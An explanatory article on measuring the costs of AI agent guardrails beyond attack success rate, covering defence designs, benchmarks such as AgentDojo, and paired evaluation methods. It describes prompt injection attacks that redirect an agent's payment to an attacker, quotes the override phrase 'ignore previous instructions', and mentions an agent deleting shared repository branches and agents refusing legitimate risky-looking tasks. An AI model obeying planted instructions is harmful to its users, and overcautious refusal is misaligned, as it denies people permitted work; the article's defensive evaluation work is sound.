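# What makes an agent guardrail deployable, beyond attack success rate

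## Agent guardrails and the costs they impose

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools may search a mailbox, run commands on a computer or move money, so a manipulated agent can do damage that a chatbot's wrong answer could not. An agent guardrail, often called a "defence" in research papers, is a check or restriction that can warn about, change or block what the agent reads or does. Guardrails are meant to stop harmful actions, but whether people can still get their work done with the guarded agent must be measured separately.

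### The agent loop

Suppose an office agent has access to a user's email, files and bank account, and the user asks it to pay the December bill, which is in the documents folder. The software around the model sends it this request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for one action, in this case reading the file. The software runs the call and adds the file's text to the model's earlier input. The model then uses this longer input to produce its next call, a payment with an amount and an account number. The loop continues until no calls remain and the agent reports back. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same cycle into six steps, including two optional ones, fetching background material from a database and reasoning before acting.

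The weak point is the tool result. The developer and the user write the instructions, but almost anyone can send an email or an invoice, and the model receives all of it as one running text with no firm boundary between instructions and data. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, to make the agent follow them. The bill-paying task comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark built to test such attacks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking work. In one of its attacks, the attacker's goal is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

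### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail can check a tool result before the model reads it, check a tool call before the software runs it, or change how the agent's loop is structured. Most designs belong to one of four families.

Detectors scan what the agent reads for text that looks like a planted instruction. Some are small classifiers, like the one in *AgentRedBench* (2026), which adds a median of about 39 milliseconds per tool response on an ordinary processor. *PromptArmor* (2025) instead prompts an off-the-shelf language model. When a detector finds such text, it may abort the run, discard the whole tool result, cut out the suspicious passage or just attach a warning, and the choice makes a big difference to the user.

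Checkers judge each proposed action before it runs, usually with a second language model. For the office agent, a checker would compare the payment with what the user asked for. The checker in *StepGuard* (2026) takes about 0.6 seconds per call, and at 4.22 calls per task that comes to roughly 2.5 seconds.

Written policies are rules that ordinary code enforces, for example that the agent may pay only accounts on an approved list. They run fast and behave predictably, but somebody has to write them and add each new supplier's account to the list.

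The fourth family separates planning from untrusted data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. In the simplest, plan-then-execute, the model commits to a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. In the dual-LLM version, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. A code-then-execute agent goes further and writes a complete program for the task in advance.

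A fixed plan provides a real guarantee, but a narrower one than it may seem. If the user asks for today's schedule to be sent to a colleague, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that colleague. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still alter the body of the email. The gap is more serious with the December bill because the account number comes from the file, so an attacker who controls the file may redirect the payment without changing the plan.

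Products combine these families. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail for a coding agent in which a detector scans tool results and adds a warning when something looks like an injection. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading files, and a language model decides whether to allow the rest. This checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also covers dangers that involve no attacker. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

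Researchers also count retraining the model and rewording its prompt as defences. Both change the agent itself, but an evaluator can measure them the same way as a check that runs outside the agent.

### Attack success and task completion

Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures that most later work uses in some form. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign task completion, which papers call benign utility, is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Completion under attack, or utility under attack, is the share of legitimate tasks it completes during an attack. In AgentDojo, a run counts towards this last measure only if the attack also causes no side effects, so a run doesn't count if the agent pays a bill as asked but the attack makes it empty the account.

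Benign task completion is a share of user tasks, while completion under attack and ASR are shares of attack runs. AgentDojo's banking section has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, and pairing each task with each goal gives 144 attack runs. Suppose an agent completes 12 of the 16 tasks when nobody attacks it. In the attack runs, it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal 90 times, carries out the attacker's goal 36 times, and does neither 18 times. Its benign task completion is then 75 percent (12/16), its completion under attack is 62.5 percent (90/144), and its ASR is 25 percent (36/144).

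Adding a guardrail that blocks every tool call lowers the ASR from 25 percent to zero, because no payment reaches the attacker. It also lowers both completion measures to zero, because no bill gets paid. Judged by ASR alone, this guardrail beats any real product that lets even one attack through.

Some published results are nearly as extreme. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks that an agent cannot plan fully in advance, because it discovers some of the necessary steps only along the way. The tasks also contain helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the results for three of the defences were as follows:

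| Guardrail | Benign task completion | Completion under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| PromptGuard2 (detector) | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| CaMeL (program written in advance) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The unguarded agent completed 32 of the 60 tasks. With the ProtectAI detector, it completed none, because the detector could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. CaMeL scored zero on all three measures with each of the four models in the main comparison, because it turns the user's request into a fixed program at the start and no fixed program can complete these tasks. This result partly reflects the benchmark, which Li and colleagues built to expose this weakness. On AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks need replanning, CaMeL has a near-zero ASR and a high completion rate. Someone whose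 agent does routine, predictable work might reasonably give more weight to the AgentDojo result.

PromptGuard2 shows why task completion needs to be measured both with and without attacks. It did not reduce completion when there were no attacks. Under attack, completion fell from about 56 percent to 21 percent, because the detector discards the entire tool result when it finds an injection, and the agent often needed the rest of that result.

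Even without a guardrail, an agent can have a low ASR because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. On the same benchmark, the unguarded Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had an ASR of 11.91 percent, less than a third of GPT-4o's, but it also completed only a tenth of its legitimate tasks.

### Five costs

An evaluation has to measure five costs next to the ASR: lost tasks, false blocks, added time, computing cost and human work, including upkeep.

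A lost task is one that the agent would have completed without the guardrail but fails to complete with it. A false block is a legitimate tool call or piece of content that the guardrail stops. Either can occur without the other. Anthropic reports that its full checking pipeline wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions in real internal traffic. The pipeline returns each refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so a typical false block leads to one retry. In AgentDojo's setup, the detector aborts the whole run, so a single false block loses the task. A fixed plan can lose a task without blocking anything if it left out a step that turned out to be necessary.

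A guardrail can also slow an agent considerably while adding little to its computing cost. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system and refers critical ones to a language model. On a set of software-repair tasks, this raised the average cost by 38 percent, or USD 0.0036 per task. It also raised the average time from 60 to 108 seconds, which a person waiting at the screen is far more likely to notice. A purely rule-based system in the same comparison added no model fees and almost no time.

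Running time means little without the task completion rate, because a guardrail can save time by ending tasks early. When Wang, Li and colleagues timed eight defences, an agent using the policy system Progent took about 79 percent as long as the unguarded agent. It was faster because Progent refused early and ended tasks the agent would otherwise have continued, and task completion fell below 30 percent.

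Human work is the guardrail burden least likely to show up in a benchmark run. It includes approving actions, writing policies, sorting out false alarms and keeping all of this current as tools change. Of the 41 defences that Wang, Li and colleagues surveyed, 10 rely on a person to approve or specify something. Even a guardrail that needs no approvals can take a lot of upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxes, which confine an agent to an isolated environment, safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration.

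*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot, measuring protection, false blocks, task completion and delay separately. None of the six did best on all four measures. Rule-based checks added almost no overhead, while guardrails that called large language models added the most.

### Why the costs bear on security

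Experience at OpenAI suggests that these costs affect security as well as comfort. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a December post about an automated code reviewer the company uses on its own software, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that defences often fail because they are so impractical that people choose not to use them: "A system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed." They therefore let the reviewer miss somewhat more real faults in exchange for fewer false alarms.

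A slow guardrail can stop fewer attacks overall than a weaker one that people leave on more often. Suppose one guardrail stops 95 percent of attacks but is so slow that people leave it on in only 60 percent of their sessions. If attacks fall evenly across sessions, it stops 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 percent of them. A faster guardrail that stops only 80 percent of attacks, but that people leave on in 95 percent of sessions, stops 76 percent. These numbers are invented, and a benchmark can't measure the usage rates.

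The OpenAI remark is a lesson from practice, not a measured result, and it concerns a tool that comments on code. A false alarm from that tool wastes a programmer's attention, whereas a guardrail's false block stops an agent in the middle of a task, which should if anything give people more reason to get around it. Some users of coding agents do switch off permission prompts altogether. Users cannot turn off a guardrail that an administrator enforces, but the interruptions may still weaken it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions.

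### Deployability as a criterion of its own

Security researchers ran into this problem long before there were agents to guard. By 2012 they had spent decades proposing replacements for the password, and websites kept on using passwords. To find out why, Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, in *The Quest to Replace Passwords*, rated 35 alternatives against 25 benefits. The field already recognised a tension between security and usability. They proposed "deployability", for lack of a better word, as a third dimension, and divided the benefits into 11 for security, 8 for usability and 6 for deployability. The last group asks whether a scheme

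- is accessible to people with disabilities,
- costs next to nothing per user,
- works with existing servers,
- works with existing browsers,
- has a record of large-scale use, and
- is free of royalties.

Most of the alternatives that Bonneau and colleagues compared with passwords did better on security, some did better on usability, and all did worse on deployability. They concede that the comparison favours passwords, because they defined four of the six deployability benefits by what passwords already achieve, but they argue that a new scheme really does face this disadvantage. An agent guardrail is in a similar position because it competes with the unguarded agent, which already works with everything its owner has installed.

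Two of their cautions apply directly to guardrails. A designer can often make a login scheme reject fewer honest users by letting it accept more impostors, and they treat the extreme form of this as cheating and penalise it under security. Blocking everything with a guardrail is the reverse, since it stops attacks by also stopping all legitimate work. They also declined to add the ratings into a total score, because one bad enough failure can rule a scheme out whatever its other merits. Two of their candidates, for example, needed two to three minutes for each login.

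The five guardrail costs do not match the 2012 categories exactly. Bonneau and colleagues counted login time and wrongful rejections under usability and expense under deployability, and they acknowledged leaving out the cost of ongoing administration and maintenance. In agent security, the meaning of "deployable" has changed again. Li and colleagues, who use the word in their title, make it depend on security and utility, and they measure utility by task completion. A guardrail could pass that test and still double the waiting time or need a full-time administrator.

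## What agent security papers report and what they leave out

Most papers on agent security report how often attacks succeed. Fewer report lost tasks, false blocks, delay, cost or human work, though how many fewer depends on which papers one counts.

### How often papers measure costs

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 274 papers into uses of agents in security work, threats to agents, and defences. Of the 86 papers on threats, 66 lead with attack success rate or an equivalent score, and only 19 of those 66 also give a utility figure under the same attack. Fourteen papers report how much time the attack took or how many tokens it used (tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and bill a model's work). These counts don't show that researchers ignore the overhead of guardrails, because the 86 papers present attacks and benchmarks.

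The survey has a separate count for defences. Of its 123 defence papers, 92 propose or test at least one technique, and they fall into four groups:

| What the paper measures | Papers | Share of the 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Security, utility, tokens and latency | 18 | 19.6% |
| Security and utility | 23 | 25.0% |
| Security and computing cost | 15 | 16.3% |
| Cost only in qualitative or theoretical terms | 36 | 39.1% |

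Of the 92 papers, 41 (45 percent) measure utility and 33 (36 percent) measure computing overhead. The last group contains a lot of conceptual work and architectural advice, which may have nothing to time. Without that group, 18 of the remaining 56 papers (32 percent) cover all four measures. The collection also includes work on things other than guardrails, such as a team of agents that debate whether a website is a phishing site. None of the four groups concerns false blocks, human work or variation between runs, so the count doesn't show how often researchers measure those.

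Wang, Li and colleagues surveyed 41 prompt injection defences and found that 33 need computation beyond the agent's own. Of these, 18 rely on another language model, 5 run a small trained model, 3 read the agent model's internal activity and 1 needs a code interpreter. Another 4 retrain the model, which takes computing power once, before anyone uses the agent, and need not slow the agent down afterwards. The remaining 2 use other methods.

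They also judged how hard each defence is to install. Of the 41 defences, 22 plug in from outside the agent, 8 change the structure of the prompt, 4 require a different underlying model, and 7 need large changes to how the agent is built. A defence that is easy to install can still be slow and expensive to run. For example, a plug-in that calls a language model at every step adds delay and expense each time. The 10 defences that need a human can take any of these forms.

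These facts describe the defences' designs and don't show what the designers measured. A defence can be one of the 18 that rely on another language model even if nobody timed the extra call.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and marked only 3 as measuring the overhead of safety mechanisms, the lowest published share. Most of the 100 papers describe agents that do security work, such as finding software flaws or breaking into test systems, rather than defences, so 3 percent is far too low as an estimate for guardrail research.

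A fairer comparison counts only the papers that measure how well a defence works. The same review has just 8 of these, a very small group. Three of them report overhead, four measure the trade-off between utility and security, and only one does both. That paper describes a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and has to withstand malicious text planted in that code. None of the review's other papers reports either measure. However, 32 of the 100 papers report how many tokens or how much money or time the agent itself uses, so researchers in this field evidently know how to measure these things, but they seldom do it separately for the safety mechanism.

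### What benchmarks make reportable

Benchmarks probably account for part of this, because the easiest numbers to publish are the ones the benchmark's software already produces. Wang, Li and colleagues compared five benchmarks for prompt injection. Four of them, including AgentDojo, measure ASR and utility, and the fifth, InjecAgent, measures only ASR. None of the five has a metric for latency, tokens or false blocks.

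Each of InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases simulates a tool call with a fixed result that contains an injection, then checks whether the agent calls the tool the attacker wants. Because the tool calls are static, the agent cannot work through a user's task, so the benchmark cannot measure task completion. It therefore would not reveal that a guardrail blocks everything.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares a pair of language-model "firewalls" with other defences, including a prompt injection detector. The Minimizer removes unnecessary data from a tool call before it runs, and the Sanitizer removes suspected instructions from the result before the agent reads it. On InjecAgent, the detector reduced successful attacks, but the benchmark could not measure its effect on benign tasks. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, benign task completion was 83 percent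 without a defence and 41 percent with the detector. An InjecAgent result can therefore show that a guardrail stops a certain kind of attack, but not that the agent remains usable with it.

Some benchmarks measure how well agents complete tasks but contain no attacks. One is τ-bench, which tests how well agents handle customer conversations, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks to it. Adding attacks takes more effort than running a ready-made security benchmark, but the original tasks were designed to be hard for agents, so a guardrail's side effects are more likely to show.

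Even ASR, which almost everyone reports, is hard to compare between papers. Shahriar and colleagues found 124 benchmarks and datasets in the threat papers, 93 of which appear in only one paper. They also found that ASR can measure different events. On the web-agent benchmark WASP, one success rate counts the runs in which an injection diverts the agent and is as high as 85.7 percent, while another counts the runs in which the attacker's goal is fully achieved and is 16.7 percent.

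Two papers can report different numbers of attempts on benchmarks with the same name. Nie and colleagues describe AgentDojo as having 629 security test cases, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran 949. The definition of success can also make a good guardrail look worse than it is. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls an attacker's tool, even if the tool does something harmless. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the 16 percent ASR that remained with their Sanitizer to this rule, because the Sanitizer is designed to leave harmless-looking results unchanged.

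### Proposals for fuller reporting

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a "systematization of knowledge" survey, proposed a Security-Efficiency-Utility framework with five measures. The framework is for guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into producing harmful answers.

Two of the measures concern security. ASR is the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer, and the pass guardrail rate is the share that the guardrail lets through. Suppose a guardrail lets through 40 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 30 of those 40. The pass guardrail rate is 40 percent and the ASR is 10 percent. Someone who saw only the ASR would credit the guardrail with the model's refusals, and might not expect the ASR to rise after moving the guardrail to a more compliant model.

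Two more measures concern efficiency:

Extra delay = T(guardrail + LLM) − T(LLM)

Extra GPU memory = M(guardrail + LLM) − M(LLM)

Here T is the average response time and M is the peak memory use of the graphics processors that run the models. If the guardrail raises the average response time from 2.0 to 2.6 seconds, the extra delay is 0.6 seconds. If it raises peak memory use from 16 to 30 gigabytes, the extra 14 gigabytes may mean buying another processor. The last measure, for utility, is the false positive rate, the share of harmless queries that the guardrail blocks.

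The framework suits a chatbot better than an agent. A chatbot answers one query at a time, so the number of blocked queries is a good measure of the harm to the user. An agent may pass through a guardrail dozens of times in one task, and the framework doesn't measure whether the agent finishes. The memory formula is useful mainly to organisations that run the guardrail on their own machines. For those that rent a model from a provider, the cost appears on their bill instead.

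The robot benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring what an agent needs, because it counts completed tasks as well as false blocks. They kept the robot's software fixed and tested each guardrail on 300 safe and 300 unsafe household instructions. They reported delay as the mean time per episode with the guardrail divided by the mean time without it, so 1.0 means no delay.

A guardrail's delay can look very different as a ratio than as a difference in seconds. Six extra seconds is a ratio of 1.1 for a one-minute task and 4 for a two-second task. If a paper also reports the time without the guardrail, readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference.

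Wang, Wang and colleagues also split protection into two measures. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harm actually happens in the simulator. These are their averages over five attacks, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions and both guardrails checking the plan as text:

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate |
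|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 47.74% |
| RoboGuard (rules) | 82.05% | 23.85% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (classifier) | 44.42% | 21.18% |

RoboGuard's bypass rate is almost twice the classifier's, but the two allow nearly the same amount of harm, because many unsafe instructions fail even when no guardrail intervenes. A buyer who cares about damage would look at the harm figures, but the bypass rate matters if the robot is expected to become more capable, since a better robot may succeed at more of the instructions that get through.

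### Win rates and other flattering numbers

Papers that do report utility can still choose a measure that makes the defence look harmless. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, criticise the win rate, which several papers use for defences that retrain the model. To calculate it, researchers give the same prompts to the defended model and to a reference model, and a strong language model such as GPT-4 judges which response is better:

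Win rate = prompts on which the judge prefers the defended model ÷ all prompts

The researchers then measure the undefended model's win rate against the same reference. If the two win rates are similar, they conclude that the defence has preserved the model's utility.

A weak reference model is easy to beat, so win rates against it can hide the damage a defence does. Suppose that the defended and undefended models each win against it on 95 of 100 prompts, but that on 100 questions with known answers the undefended model gets 80 right and the defended one 60. The win rates are identical even though the defence has reduced the model's correct answers by a quarter. A second problem, raised by Jia and colleagues, is that both models in the comparison may be poor. Some papers compare the defended model with a version retrained on clean data. If that retraining has already damaged the model, a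 draw between the two doesn't show that the defended model works as well as the original.

To fix this, they also measure absolute utility, which is the average score of the model's responses against correct or reference answers. The scoring method depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 or 0. For summaries, it can be ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the response shares with a reference summary. By this measure, two well-known retraining defences, StruQ and SecAlign, substantially reduced models' general ability, contrary to the results reported in their original papers.

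Win rates are still useful for open-ended writing, which has no correct answer to compare with, and Jia and colleagues ask for absolute measures in addition to them. The problem is smaller for agents, because benign task completion is already an absolute measure, but it remains when a paper tests a retrained model only on chat prompts and then recommends it for agents.

Jia and colleagues make a similar criticism of papers that summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots detected attacks against false alarms at every possible threshold. This equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen injected text a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A deployed detector has to use one threshold, fixed before it sees the traffic, and a high AUC does not guarantee that anyone will find a good threshold beforehand. Jia and colleagues found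 detectors with high AUCs that raised many false alarms, missed many attacks, or both. They recommend reporting the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which for a guardrail correspond to the false-block rate and the miss rate.

### Six evaluations compared

The table covers six evaluations from 2025 and 2026. The first two come from papers that propose a defence, and the other four test existing defences. The row for IPIGuard, a defence that plans tool calls as a dependency graph, is based on the summary by Shahriar and colleagues. A dash means that the measure is not among those the paper lists, or for IPIGuard those the summary lists, so an appendix may still report a figure.

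| Evaluation | Benign completion | False blocks | Latency | Tokens or money | Upkeep | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues (firewalls) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| IPIGuard | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Jia and colleagues (prompt injection defences) | Partly: language tasks without tools | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues (jailbreak guardrails) | – | Yes | Yes | Partly: GPU memory | – | – |
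| Wang, Li and colleagues (prompt injection defences) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Partly: which designs need a person | – |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues (robot guardrails) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |

Upkeep is the most consistent omission. Wang, Li and colleagues record which designs depend on people, but no paper in the table reports the hours spent writing rules, reviewing alarms or adapting the guardrail to a new tool. This is understandable, because a benchmark run lasts only hours, while upkeep continues for as long as the guardrail is in use.

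Papers also rarely report false blocks and running costs together, and no row has both a false-block rate and a figure in tokens or money. This is probably because people who test detectors count false alarms on harmless texts, while people who test whole agents count finished tasks and the tokens used. A guardrail for an agent needs both kinds of measurement.

### What a reader can infer from an incomplete paper

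A paper may still report enough to estimate some of its missing figures. For example, Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of several rival defences on AgentDojo, so they printed the published figures instead. For one of these defences, MELON, which detects injections by rerunning the agent's steps, they give a benign completion rate of 68.04 percent with no margin of error.

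AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, and 66 out of 97 is 68.04 percent. With the number of tasks known, the missing margin is easy to approximate. For a share p of n tasks, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which here is 1.96 × √(0.6804 × 0.3196 ÷ 97), or about 9 percentage points. The Sanitizer's benign completion in the same comparison is 74.09 percent. That is only 6 points higher, so these two figures alone do not establish that it loses fewer tasks than MELON.

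The formula can also be used to check margins that a paper does print. CaMeL's benign completion is listed as 53.60 percent, plus or minus 9.9 points, which matches the formula's result for 97 tasks. The detector's 41.49 percent is listed with a margin of 3.9 points, but the formula gives 9.8 for 97 tasks. A margin of 3.9 is about right for 629 runs, the number of attack cases in one version of AgentDojo, which suggests that somebody used the wrong count. Small margins are worth checking because they make small differences between guardrails look meaningful.

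If benign completion is missing, completion under attack can serve as a rough minimum. The entry for PromptArmor has no benign figure but reports 68.68 percent completion under attack. A guardrail that often disrupted ordinary work would also disrupt it during attacks, so PromptArmor's benign completion is unlikely to be much lower than that. In the AgentDojo comparison, no defence's completion was more than one point lower without attacks than with them. However, low completion under attack does not imply low benign completion, because a guardrail can lower the first without lowering the second, as PromptGuard2 did on AgentDyn.

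Readers can sometimes estimate missing latency and token figures from a system's design. In the firewall system, the Minimizer processes every tool call before it runs and the Sanitizer processes every result, and both are language models. A task with five tool calls therefore needs ten extra model calls, or five if only the Sanitizer is in use, and the agent has to wait for each one before it continues. A reader who knows the latency and price of a model call on their own system can use this count to make a first estimate. A low published latency needs more caution because it may come from early refusals, as it did with Progent.

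A paper's description of its set-up usually gives the best clues to upkeep. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that PromptArmor used different system messages for different benchmarks, so a buyer might reasonably expect to write another one for their own agent. They also note that CaMeL needs a custom interpreter and policies specific to each field of work. Phrases such as "domain-specific policy", "approved list" or "tuned threshold" refer to work that somebody did before the experiment and will probably have to repeat when the tools change.

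A false-block rate is much harder to work out from the reported results. With the Sanitizer, benign completion on AgentDojo fell from 83 to 74 percent, a net loss of 9 tasks in every 100. The Sanitizer may have cut harmless text only in those tasks, or also in dozens of others that the agent completed anyway, and the completion figures would be the same. To find out, someone has to check the logs for what the guardrail removed.

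## Setting up a fair comparison with and without the guardrail

To measure how much a guardrail hinders legitimate work, an evaluator runs the same legitimate tasks with and without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares the outcomes task by task. Most errors come from changing something else along with the guardrail, or from running too few tasks to detect a drop in performance.

### What to hold fixed

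The agent's model, tools and prompts, the tasks, and the grader (the code, model or person that decides whether a task is complete) must be the same with and without the guardrail. In the *StepGuard* evaluation, for example, all runs use the same model, tasks, tool environments and decoding settings (which control how the model picks each word), and only the guardrail differs.

A model's name does not identify it precisely enough, because providers can change the model behind the name. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer infrastructure, therefore fixes and records the agent software version and the exact model version. It excludes vendors' "routers", which assign each request to a model and can change those assignments without notice.

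The agent software affects results even when the model stays the same. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 in two agent programs with the same task prompts and tools. Of the legitimate tasks that look risky, it completed 28.1 percent in Codex and 36.6 percent in OpenClaw. If installing a guardrail also means switching agent programs, a difference of this size could be mistaken for the guardrail's effect.

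Both conditions also need the same processors, memory and time limits. In Anthropic's internal experiments, described in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. A guardrail that runs on the agent's own machine will use some of those resources, so the agent may fail more tasks. If the limits match those in real use, these failures are a real drawback of the guardrail.

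### Choosing the legitimate tasks

The best test tasks come from the agent's own past work, sampled in proportion to how often each kind occurs. A public benchmark has its own mix of tasks. AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks, for example, include 40 for office work, 21 for messaging, 20 for travel and 16 for banking. If a guardrail makes the agent fail 4 banking tasks it would otherwise complete, and affects no others, the overall completion rate falls by 4.1 percentage points, but a company whose agent only handles payments should expect a drop of 25 points.

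Other benchmarks besides AgentDojo also favour guardrails with a fixed plan. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that in most prompt injection benchmarks, the next step rarely depends on what the agent reads. The sample should therefore include some tasks where it does.

The comparison should also include tasks that look suspicious but are allowed, because guardrails tend to flag these by mistake. Of the 307 false alarms analysed in *StepGuard*, 43.6 percent involved harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7 percent involved suspicious material that the agent handled safely. For an office agent, suitable tasks might be paying a new supplier, deleting files at the user's request, or summarising an email thread about a phishing attack.

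One way to write permitted tasks for the comparison is to start from a forbidden task and change only what makes it forbidden. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, pairs sending an internal report to an unauthorised outsider with sending an approved report to an authorised colleague. A guardrail that blocks both is reacting to the tasks' surface similarity rather than to whether the action is authorised.

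Yang and colleagues start with an openly harmful task and write three related tasks: a disguised version of it, an ordinary legitimate task that uses the same tools, and a legitimate task that looks risky. With no added guardrail, GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5 percent of the disguised harmful actions but completed only 28.7 percent of the risky-looking legitimate tasks. A guardrail cannot cause failures on tasks the agent already fails, which limits how well the risky-looking tasks can measure the guardrail's effect on legitimate work. An evaluator should first check the completion rate without the guardrail, then use the ordinary tasks to find out whether the agent fails from caution or lack of skill.

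Each legitimate task also needs a list of the calls it authorises, because an agent can do something wrong during legitimate work. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against attackers who talk to them, one guardrail intervened in 32 of 1,242 runs with no attack. Every call it blocked in those runs was unauthorised, but without the list an evaluator would have counted them all as false blocks.

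### Why one run is not enough

An agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word, did not remove this variation. In one such pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour. The evaluator should instead use the deployed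 agent's settings and repeat the runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference at typical noise levels takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The number depends heavily on the tasks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for improving agents automatically, estimates that detecting a 3.4-point difference takes 5 runs per method on one spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench.

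An easy way to measure the noise is to run the unguarded agent twice and compare the two sets of runs as if the second had a guardrail. Any difference between them is noise, and the harm a real guardrail does to performance has to be larger than that to be detectable.

### Comparing task by task

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, completing 150 without a guardrail and 144 with it. The task-by-task results are as follows:

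| | Completed with guardrail | Failed with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without guardrail | 137 | 13 |
| Failed without guardrail | 7 | 43 |

The net loss is 13 − 7 = 6 tasks, or 3 points. Only the 20 tasks with different outcomes carry information about the guardrail, and their share, d, is 20/200 = 0.10. The 95 percent interval for the loss is roughly

3 points ± 1.96 × √(d ÷ n) = 3 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 200) = 3 ± 4.4 points

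An evaluator who had only the two totals would have to treat them as independent samples, and the margin would be 8.6 points. Pairing the results by task halves that margin because it cancels out the variation from some tasks being easy and others hard in both conditions. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty because it needs no extra runs.

McNemar's test uses the same 20 tasks. If the guardrail made no difference, each task would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would then occur about 26 percent of the time, so this result doesn't establish a loss.

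### A worked case: four memory defences

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, applied a paired design to agents with long-term memory. Such an agent extracts facts from a conversation, stores them, and retrieves the most relevant ones when it has to answer a question. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into the store that the agent later treats as fact. Bhowmik used no attacks and measured only what four defences cost in ordinary use:

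- Sanitisation blocks any message that matches one of eight suspicious patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- Provenance checking blocks messages that do not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks a language model whether each message is suspicious before the agent stores anything from it.
- The reranker asks a language model whether to trust or drop each of the ten memories retrieved for a question. The model receives neither the question nor the message that the memory came from.

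The tests used five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of dialogues with questions about them. To save money, Bhowmik kept only the first 150 messages of each, which removed the evidence for most of the 999 questions. Results on those questions would have reflected the missing messages rather than the defences, so Bhowmik kept only the 266 that were still answerable. A cap of 75 questions per conversation left 255, of which 200 ask about facts and 55 ask about things the conversation doesn't support, where the agent should decline to answer.

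There were six conditions: no defence, each of the four defences alone, and all four together. Each condition ran three times on each of the five conversations, for a total of 90 runs. A single Gemini model extracted the memories, answered the questions and powered the two defences that need a language model. A model from another company graded the factual answers. An automatic check of every run's log confirmed that each call had gone to the right model.

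A question counted as correct if the agent got it right in at least two of the three runs. Bhowmik took the difference from the undefended agent on each question, averaged these differences within each conversation, and then averaged the five conversations. To find the 95 percent intervals, Bhowmik redrew the questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the result. These are the results for the factual questions:

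| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Extra tokens | Share blocked or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | includes zero | 0% | 0% of messages |
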